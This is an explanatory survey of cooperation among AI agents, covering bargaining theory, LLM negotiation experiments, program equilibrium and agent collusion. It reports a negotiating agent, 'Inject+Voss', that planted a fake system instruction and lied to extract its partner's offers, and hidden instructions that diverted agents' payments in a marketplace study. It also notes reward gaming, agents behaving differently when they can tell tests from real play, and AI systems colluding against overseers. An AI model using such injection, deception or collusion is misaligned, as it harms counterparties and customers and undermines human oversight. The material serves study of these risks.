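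One suggestion from Tomašev and colleagues borrows from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, and the users' agents would bid with it for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The result would count as fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They acknowledge that equal budgets may not be enough, because a more capable agent can bid more cleverly and get more out of what it buys. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need some other protection.

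They also propose "mission economies", in which the currency rewards agents for progress on a public goal such as limiting climate change. Critics of similar policies for human economies object that governments define missions too simply, favour particular industries and overlook side effects. AI agents may also find ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

Participants in all these markets need a way to tell which agents to trust. A marketplace could give a seller's agent a digitally signed certificate for each completed sale, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before dealing with it. The certificate is only as trustworthy as the marketplace that issued it. A scheme that gives every user an equal budget also has to stop one person from posing as thousands of users. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a unique human is behind each account, for instance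 through an iris scan or vouching by other verified people.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of enforcement. Automated overseers would watch transactions and flag suspicious ones, a second set of programs could freeze an account while collecting evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Automated oversight would keep up with the agents, but people would have to trust the overseers, which may share the weaknesses of the models they supervise. Responsibility is also hard to assign when harm arises from many agents' interactions. Tomašev and colleagues would let the law treat such a group as a single body, much like a company. Someone would still have to decide who belongs to the group and who pays the damages.

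Enough people have to adopt the rules before anyone can enforce them. A company that keeps its agents inside a supervised market is held back by the restrictions, while everyone benefits from the lower risk of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues observe that no single actor controls how permeable the agent economy becomes, so its users and developers face a collective action problem of their own. They recommend starting with small supervised trials in which a single authority can set the rules and see whether they work. For example, agents could manage the electricity of a university campus or share out water in one farming district.

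## How can agents divide the gains from cooperation?

Two agents who decide to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma have nothing left to settle, since each gets 2. In most deals, the agents must also agree on how to divide the gain. If a buyer would pay up to 80 for a machine and a seller would accept 60, any price in between benefits both, but each unit added to the price moves one unit from the buyer to the seller, so they rank the possible prices in opposite orders. Economists call this a bargaining problem. If both agents hold out for the best terms, they may lose the whole gain. An enforceable contract helps only once they have agreed on its terms.

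### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950, a year before his paper on non-cooperative games, Nash proposed a rule for choosing among deals. It depends on each agent's fallback, the payoff that agent gets if the talks fail. Suppose A and B can divide 10 units however they like, and get 2 and 0 respectively if they fail to agree. If A receives *x*, it gains *x* − 2 over its fallback and B gains 10 − *x*. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of these gains,

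(*x* − 2)(10 − *x*).

The product is highest when *x* is 6, where it equals 16, compared with 15 when *x* is 5 or 7. A therefore gets 6 and B gets 4, so each gains 4 over its fallback. A gets more because it would lose less if they failed to agree. If A's fallback rose from 2 to 4, its share would rise from 6 to 7, even though it never uses the fallback.

Nash did not start from the product. He listed four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all if the agents may also choose between deals by lottery:

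- **Efficiency:** no other deal would be a Pareto improvement.
- **Symmetry:** agents in identical positions get the same.
- **Independence of units:** the deal does not depend on the scale used to measure either agent's payoff.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** ruling out deals that the agents would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

The third condition is why Nash multiplied the gains instead of adding them. If B's payoffs are measured in half-units, they all double. The product then doubles for every division, so the same division still has the largest product. A rule that maximised the sum, however, would now give B as much as possible.

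The fourth condition is more controversial. Suppose both fallbacks are 0 and B has no use for more than 6 of the 10 units. Nash's rule still gives each agent 5, because B's limit only rules out divisions that would not have been selected anyway. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule that gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get at most 10 and B at most 6, so A gets 6.25 and B gets 3.75, which is 62.5 per cent of the maximum for each.

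### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's conditions describe a reasonable result but not how the agents would reach it. Ariel Rubinstein modeled the bargaining process in 1982, and Kraus later adapted his model for information servers. A makes the first offer, and B either accepts it or makes the next one. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the gains by δ.

Let *s* be the share that the proposer can secure. If B rejects A's offer, B becomes the proposer and gets *s* one round later, which is worth δ*s* now. A therefore has to offer B δ*s* and can keep the rest, so

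*s* = 1 − δ*s*, which gives *s* = 1/(1 + δ).

The first proposer gets two thirds if δ is 0.5 and about 53 per cent if δ is 0.9. B accepts at once in both cases, and Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

Patience matters much more when the agents differ in it. If A and B have discount factors δA and δB, and A proposes first, A's share is (1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB). With δA = 0.9 and δB = 0.4, A gets 94 per cent. Swapping the two values reduces A's share to 16 per cent, even though A still proposes first.

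When both agents are equally patient and δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the split becomes equal, as Nash's rule recommends for equal fallbacks. The two theories also agree when the fallbacks differ. Suppose A and B divide the 10 units from the earlier example, and each rejection ends the talks with probability 1 − δ, leaving A with 2 and B with 0. Agreeing gains them 8 units in total, and the proposer gets its fallback plus 8/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, A ends up with 6.21 when it proposes first and 5.79 when B does. Both figures approach 6, A's share under Nash's rule, as δ approaches 1.

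### Why worthwhile deals fail

Both theories assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs. A real buyer and seller usually hide their limits, and each can gain by misstating them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism would remove their incentive to lie, but an outsider would have to subsidize the trade. If the buyer values the machine at 80 and the seller at 60, the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would receive 80, so the outsider would have to pay the remaining 20.

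Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism avoids this problem when each agent's value is private and neither knows in advance whether a trade would be worthwhile. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) describes the theorem as showing that no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade, whatever the likely range of values, if it must also make honesty each agent's best strategy, leave neither agent expecting to lose by taking part, and operate without outside money.

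Without outside money, only the risk of losing the deal can discourage exaggeration. In a standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the machine at 80 offers about 62 and a seller whose cost is 60 asks for 65, so they do not trade, although a deal would have created a gain of 20. Agents in this equilibrium trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable, so the agents still realise 84 per cent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no mechanism does better in this example.

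Other distributions of values can be worse. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best available mechanism always secures at least half of the possible gains on average, and that no mechanism can guarantee more than half in general. Making the agents more intelligent would not remove these losses, because the theorem already assumes perfect rationality.

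### Dividing what a group earns

With three or more agents, some can threaten to leave and make their own deal. Cooperative game theory, which assumes agreements can be enforced, offers several ways to divide a group's earnings. Suppose L owns a left glove, and R1 and R2 each own a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing.

The core is the set of divisions where no group of agents could make all its members better off by leaving. Suppose L gets 0.8, R1 gets 0.2 and R2 gets nothing. L and R2 could both do better by leaving and splitting the value of their pair of gloves, with 0.9 for L and 0.1 for R2. Whenever R1 or R2 gets anything, L and the other one can both gain by leaving in the same way, so the only division in the core gives L everything.

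In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide the gains. If the agents join the group one at a time, each can be credited with the value it adds when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

| Order of arrival | L adds | R1 adds | R2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R1, R2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L, R2, R1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R1, L, R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R1, R2, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
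| R2, L, R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2, R1, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole value, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, gives nothing to an agent that never adds value, and gives each agent the same total whether the agents divide the gains from two separate ventures together or one at a time.

The two answers differ because the core depends on what agents can demand, while the Shapley value depends on what they contribute. L can make the two owners of right gloves compete until the price of a right glove falls to zero. But each right glove completes the pair in one of the six orders in which the agents can join, so its owner's Shapley value is 1/6. The Shapley division is not stable here, because L and R1 together get 5/6 and could get 1 by leaving. The core, however, can be empty. If any two of three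 agents can seize a prize of 1, every pair must get at least 1 to stay, which would require a total of 1.5 when only 1 is available.

### Credit in teams of learning agents

AI researchers use the Shapley value to work out how much each agent contributed when they train a team that shares a reward. If every agent received the full reward, training would encourage an agent that did nothing as much as one that did all the work.

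Crediting each agent with the amount the team would lose without it can fail when agents can replace one another. In the glove game, the team earns the same amount if only R1 or only R2 is removed, so both get zero credit and neither learns to bring a glove. If neither brings one, the team earns nothing. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/6, so both still have a reason to learn to contribute.

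The exact calculation is impractical for large teams, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which agents could join, and train a neural network to estimate what each group would earn. Jianhong Wang and colleagues introduced one such method, the Shapley Q-value, in 2020. The estimates may be poor for groups that rarely form during training. A Shapley division can also be unstable, but that doesn't matter here because the agents belong to one developer and cannot leave.

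### Competing standards of fairness

Agents with different owners may fail to agree even if they all want to be fair. Baumann points out that one agent may consider Nash's solution fair while another prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In the example where B can use only 6 of the 10 units, A could ask for 6.25 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution and B for 5 under Nash's. Their claims would total 11.25 units, and each could think the other greedy.

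Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in learning agents. In one of their games, two agents choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Three reasonable standards give three different answers:

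| Standard | What it maximises | Recommendation | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Total payoff | Bach | 4 and 1 |
| Egalitarian | Payoff of the worse-off agent | Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
| Nash | Product of the gains | Toss a coin for both | 3 and 1.5 |

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then paired them. The training methods were LOLA and a form of tit for tat that aims at whichever standard of fairness the developer chooses. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where only one outcome looks like cooperation, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In a repeated version of the concert game and a modified Coin Game, agents did slightly worse when they shared a standard and much worse when they didn't. In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different standard of fairness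 for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards and let it switch when its partner seemed to be following another one. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common. However, if one agent accepts only one standard, a flexible partner ends up following it. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, but two stubborn agents may get nothing. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which companies might not want to reveal.

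### Negotiating by instruction

Principals can tell language-model agents how to bargain in ordinary language. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions in a contest modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance.

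Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points than cold agents in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents got better terms but reached agreement less often. A warm agent may therefore suit a buyer or seller who has few alternatives better than one who can easily go elsewhere. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to be ruthless. Other agents walked away from it so often that it did badly even at claiming value for itself.

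The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by writing out its objectives and the terms at which it would walk away. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used a message that looked like a system instruction to ask the other agent for its opening, middle and final offers, falsely promising that it would not see them. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent, though its partners rated the experience of negotiating with it among the worst in the contest. Varian had warned in 1995 that agents might reveal their owners' limits.

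### Do stronger models win better terms?

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model. The seller posted an opening price, and neither agent knew the other's price limit. In a third of the negotiations, no price could have benefited both agents.

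OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took the largest share of the gains in both roles, 47 per cent as buyer and 77 per cent as seller. It also closed the most deals that could benefit both sides, 98 per cent as buyer and 96 per cent as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and did worst, taking 24 per cent of the gains and reaching a deal in 86 per cent of cases. When o3 was the buyer and no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time. The prompts recommended starting with an aggressive offer, so some of o3's advantage may come from following this advice better.

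*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, although other players often rejected those proposals. People and language models earned similar totals with different strategies.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much a stronger model helps when agents trade people's real possessions. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had a budget of $100. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. The employees exchanged the goods in only one version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the four versions, each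 employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

People made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated their deals equally fair with either model. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, which suggests that the model mattered more than the instructions, at least among colleagues in a friendly market.

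In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew whether demand was high or low negotiated an order quantity and a payment with a supplier. The strongest model from each company secured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains on average, and the weakest secured 91 per cent. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

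A model's strength was a less reliable guide to its share of the gains. Among OpenAI's models, strength helped a little. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the gains, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But when the companies' strongest models played one another, Gemini-3-Pro got 67 per cent as buyer and 48 per cent as seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27 per cent as seller. A strong model can therefore bargain poorly in a particular role, though these pairings do not test whether a weak model from one company would beat a strong one from another.

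The agents' stated patience affected the division more than anything else Liang and Xu varied, as one would expect from Rubinstein's model. It explained 90 per cent of the variation their design produced. But the agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory. A principal can also tell its agent to act more patient than the principal is, a choice that Rubinstein's bargainers did not have.

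### Markets with many agents

In a larger market, an agent has to find a good partner before it can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. Customers wanted particular dishes or building services, with features such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer.

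When the system showed each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All the models did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still with longer lists. When the list grew from three results to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

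Some businesses also tried to deceive the customers' agents with false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. Agents have made mistakes in other markets too. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that shopping agents sometimes overspent, and *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) notes that they also failed to reach deals that would have benefited both sides.

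Every model Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. The researchers estimated that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a business could gain more by answering faster than by lowering its price or improving its service.

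## What can programs do to cooperate that people cannot?

Anyone who has a program's code can copy it, read it, or run it in advance to see what it will do. This can make cooperation rational in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the agents will never meet again and nobody can enforce a promise.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose two people send copies of the same program to play the running example, and the program has this information. If it doesn't randomise, both copies will make the same choice, so they will get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. That seems a good reason to cooperate. But the usual argument for defecting still applies, because each copy gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

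Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that whether an agent should cooperate with its copy depends on one's theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by how well it can expect to do given that it takes that action. It should cooperate, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its copy will too. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes, so it should defect, since its choice does not cause its copy's.

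The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out this conflict in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about it. A causal theorist can admit that copies earn more if they all cooperate, but still insist that each would have got 3 by defecting alone. An evidential theorist replies that an exact copy can never defect alone. People hardly ever face such a case, but software does, since many users may run the same agent.

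More often, an agent will meet a program that is similar but not identical. Suppose it believes the other agent will make the same choice as it does with probability *b* and defect otherwise. Cooperating then brings 2*b* on average, while defecting brings 1, because the other agent defects either way. An agent that reasons evidentially should therefore cooperate if *b* is above 1/2. If it instead expects the other agent to do the opposite of what it does in the remaining cases, defecting brings *b* + 3(1 − *b*) on average, and it should cooperate only if *b* is above 3/4.

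*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason in this way. Before a single Prisoner's Dilemma, nine models were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without a score, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time, as in *CoopEval*. With a score, six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

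Of the other three models, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at higher scores. In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated were mostly trying to maximise their own payoff, and many treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did.

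Some models relied on these scores too readily. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models themselves compared their reasoning with another model's, they consistently judged the two to be very similar. A dishonest agent might therefore win their cooperation by appearing similar, and then defect.

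### Programs that read each other's code

The dispute between decision theories does not arise if the principals, rather than the programs, are the players. Each principal submits a program, and each program receives the other's code, then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither principal gains by submitting a different program.

Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004, but McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998 had already described such games. All of them found the same solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, they get 2 each. A principal who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Causal reasoning is enough here, because submitting a different program causes the other program to act differently.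 The payoffs are the same as with a mediator, but the principals don't have to trust a third party.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs of this kind. They can support any payoffs that players could produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum. As in repeated games, the result need not be fair. In the running example, A's program might always cooperate while B's cooperates 60 per cent of the time, which gives A 1.2 and B 2.4. A does best to accept this if each program defects against any program other than its agreed partner.

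This solution is also fragile. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Oesterheld points out that one extra space in one program's code would make both programs defect. The same would happen if one program were written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Principals could agree on the exact text, but only if they can talk beforehand, and programs with other work to do will usually need different code anyway.

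### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates", and defects otherwise. Against a copy, the proof is easy because both halves of the statement mean the same thing. Changing the spacing or the order of the instructions makes no difference.

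Another program cooperates only if it can prove that the program it faces will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate with each other, even though each one's action depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that if a logical system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The proof system can establish this implication by examining the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds such a proof and cooperates.

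Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and four co-authors published this idea in 2014. LaVictoire traces it to a workshop in April 2013 and to attempts to formalize decision theory. Their programs could search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved that the programs still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided that both limits are high enough. The two limits can differ.

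Whether programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier than requiring a proof of cooperation. This happens because Löb's theorem works just as well with the two actions swapped. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program meets one that cooperates only after proving that the other will cooperate. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways. The program that requires a proof of cooperation never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other cooperates.

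### Simulating the other program

A program can also run the other program and copy its action. If both programs do this, they never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

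Suppose B uses this program, and A's program cooperates with probability *p* when it faces B. A's program cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, so it cooperates with the same probability there. B therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With the running payoffs, A expects

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

If ε is below 1/2, A's expected payoff rises with *p*, the probability that A cooperates, so A does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. If ε is 0.01, a program that always defects gets only 1.02. If ε were above 1/2, B would cooperate so often regardless of A's choice that A would gain by defecting.

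When both principals submit the program, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain cooperates with probability ε without simulating further. The probability that the chain continues beyond *n* programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each principal gets 2. Neither principal can do better by submitting a different program, so this is a program equilibrium.

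Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with simulations replacing earlier rounds. A smaller ε leaves less for a defector to exploit but makes the chain longer, with an average of 100 programs when ε = 0.01. Oesterheld told AXRP that a clever compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could detect the pattern and skip most of this work.

Principals don't all have to choose the same approach. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program and the proof-based programs cooperate with one another. For example, a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" will find one, because the simulating program copies its cooperation. A weakness of the simulating program is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3.

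With three or more players, the method can also fail to finish. A program that simulates two others with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. The programs can then achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its guaranteed minimum. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

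### When only one side can simulate

Simulating the other agent doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the simulating agent remains free to choose afterwards, since it still gains by defecting. Simulation can help when the only obstacle is a lack of trust. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a game in which A can give B $10. The money triples before B receives it, and B can then return some of it. Since B has no reason to return anything, A gives nothing.

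Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues studied games in which one player can pay to simulate another. Suppose A can pay $1 to simulate B's program, which either returns $15 or keeps all $30. In one equilibrium, B's principal has a 90% chance of submitting a program that returns $15 and a 10% chance of submitting one that keeps everything. Half the time, A runs the simulation and gives B the money only if the program would return $15. The rest of the time, A gives the money without checking.

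A gains $3.50 on average whether it checks or not, and B gets $15 on average with either program, so neither can do better by changing. Both are better off than if A gave nothing. B returns the money more often when simulation is cheaper, and this equilibrium disappears if a simulation costs more than about $3.33.

When B's program has to decide, it could be in the real game or in a simulation. Suppose the other player simulates it once with probability 1/2 before the real game. Some philosophers would say that, at the moment of decision, the probability that there is no simulation is still 1/2. Others say it is 1/3, because the program could be in any of three situations: the only run, the simulation, or the real run after a simulation. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, agents generally decide well if they combine the first answer with evidential decision theory or the second with causal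 decision theory.

### Giving up options step by step

Programs can also change a game before playing it by giving up some of their options. Yuan Deng and Conitzer studied "disarmament games", in which players take turns doing this and each can verify what the other has given up. Two countries reduce their nuclear arsenals in a similar way, since neither wants to disarm first and then find that the other has kept its weapons.

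In the running example, an agent that committed to always cooperating would get 0, because the other would still defect. But A could commit to cooperating at least 10 per cent of the time, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. If B then makes the same commitment, A gains 0.2. An agent that stops making commitments avoids the loss from its next step but misses the larger gain from the other's reply.

A plan with a known last step would unravel from the end, like a repeated game with a known last round. To avoid this, the steps can keep shrinking indefinitely, as long as each is more than half the size of the one before. A program can commit to each step by adding lines of code that rule out certain probabilities of defecting, but a person would find it hard to make such commitments credible.

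Conitzer and Oesterheld report that disarmament can always lead to cooperation if players can give up particular probabilities in this way. If they can give up only whole actions, disarmament sometimes fails, and computing whether it can succeed may take too long.

### Cooperating with less information

Methods that read or simulate a program assume full access to it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and others, analyzes what agents can achieve if they see only one number that measures how different they are. Each principal chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

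If both principals choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold by 0.1. Each agent now sees a number that is 0.1 higher on average. A's agent also has a lower threshold, so it cooperates 20 per cent less often, which saves A 0.2. B's agent cooperates 10 per cent less often, which costs A 0.2. A gains nothing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If cooperation were worth slightly more to the partner than in the running example, A would lose by lowering its threshold.

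A single number measuring how much programs differ can support all the outcomes that full access to their code can, if the measure is suitable. Neural networks given such a number generally learned to defect when they started from random settings and learned from their own payoffs, but they achieved partial cooperation if they had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents.

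In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have partial information about their opponents. They formalised this branch of game theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. The researchers then built a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, in which each program receives only the probabilities of facing each of the eight. A program cooperates if it is likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with, and the required probability is higher for more cautious programs.

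Cooperation appeared suddenly as information increased. When programs required a probability of 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection if information about how programs behave removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it under replicator dynamics. The threshold was 14 per cent when programs required a probability of 50 per cent, and programs that required certainty needed full information.

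The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about a few pairings whose outcome depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supported full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems cooperating against their overseers, so they see these results as a reason to limit what such systems can learn about one another.

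### Language models that read and write strategies

Early contests suggested that programs would struggle to use one another's code. In one open tournament in 2013, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced all the names in the code.

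Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. After each ten-round game, the agents could read the opponent's latest program and rewrite their own. The programs examined each other's code most in the first game and much less later, when many used simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Under replicator dynamics, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over the population in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the agents with no instructions about deception took over.

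Each game lasted ten rounds, so ordinary reciprocity may explain much of the cooperation. Glass tested single decisions, using strategies written in plain English. A language model reads both players' strategies and works out what the first player's strategy implies. That player then either shares a sum equally or keeps it all. Each strategy played both roles against every other strategy.

Seven of the nine strategies took the other player's strategy into account, and all seven ranked above always sharing, which came eighth, and always taking, which came last. The winner shared only with players that would share with it. The payoffs favoured this result, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, compared with twice as much in the running example.

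### Systems that nobody can fully read

The main objection is that real AI systems are rarely open to inspection. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do. A network that took another as input would also need an input at least as large as the other network. Owners may also prefer secrecy. A trading firm, for example, doesn't want competitors to know how its program works.

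Simulation avoids part of the problem, because a program can run a neural network without understanding it. Glass suggests replacing proof with a language model's judgement. The model can recognise the same strategy described in different words, though it will sometimes misread a description. A principal could also keep its main system private and have it write a short program that makes the decision, as Kimi K2 did. Oesterheld notes that human institutions already work with partial transparency. Governments publish their laws and constitutions, and some announce rules such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists.

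These replies all require that what an agent shows reliably predicts what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each principal can change its program's behaviour without changing what the other side observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program therefore supports cooperation only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real game, and publishing code helps only if others can check that it is the code being run.

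## When does cooperation between agents harm others?

The payoff tables so far show payoffs only for the players, which is enough when their choices affect nobody else. But when two sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more, and the tables leave out that loss.

### Two sellers and their buyers

In Bertrand competition, sellers compete by setting prices. If two sellers offer identical goods, buyers go to the cheaper one, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price barely covers the cost. If the goods differ a little, a seller keeps some customers even when its rival is cheaper, so prices settle somewhat above cost.

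Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, describe the second case with a simple formula, in which a seller's sales fall with its own price and rise with its rival's. Suppose the product costs 2 to make and each seller sells

14 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other seller's price)

units. If the sellers meet only once, both charge 6 in equilibrium. A single owner of both firms would charge 8. At these two prices, the sellers' profits are:

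| | Other seller charges 8 | Other seller charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 8** | 36, 36 | 24, 40 |
| **Seller charges 6** | 40, 24 | 32, 32 |

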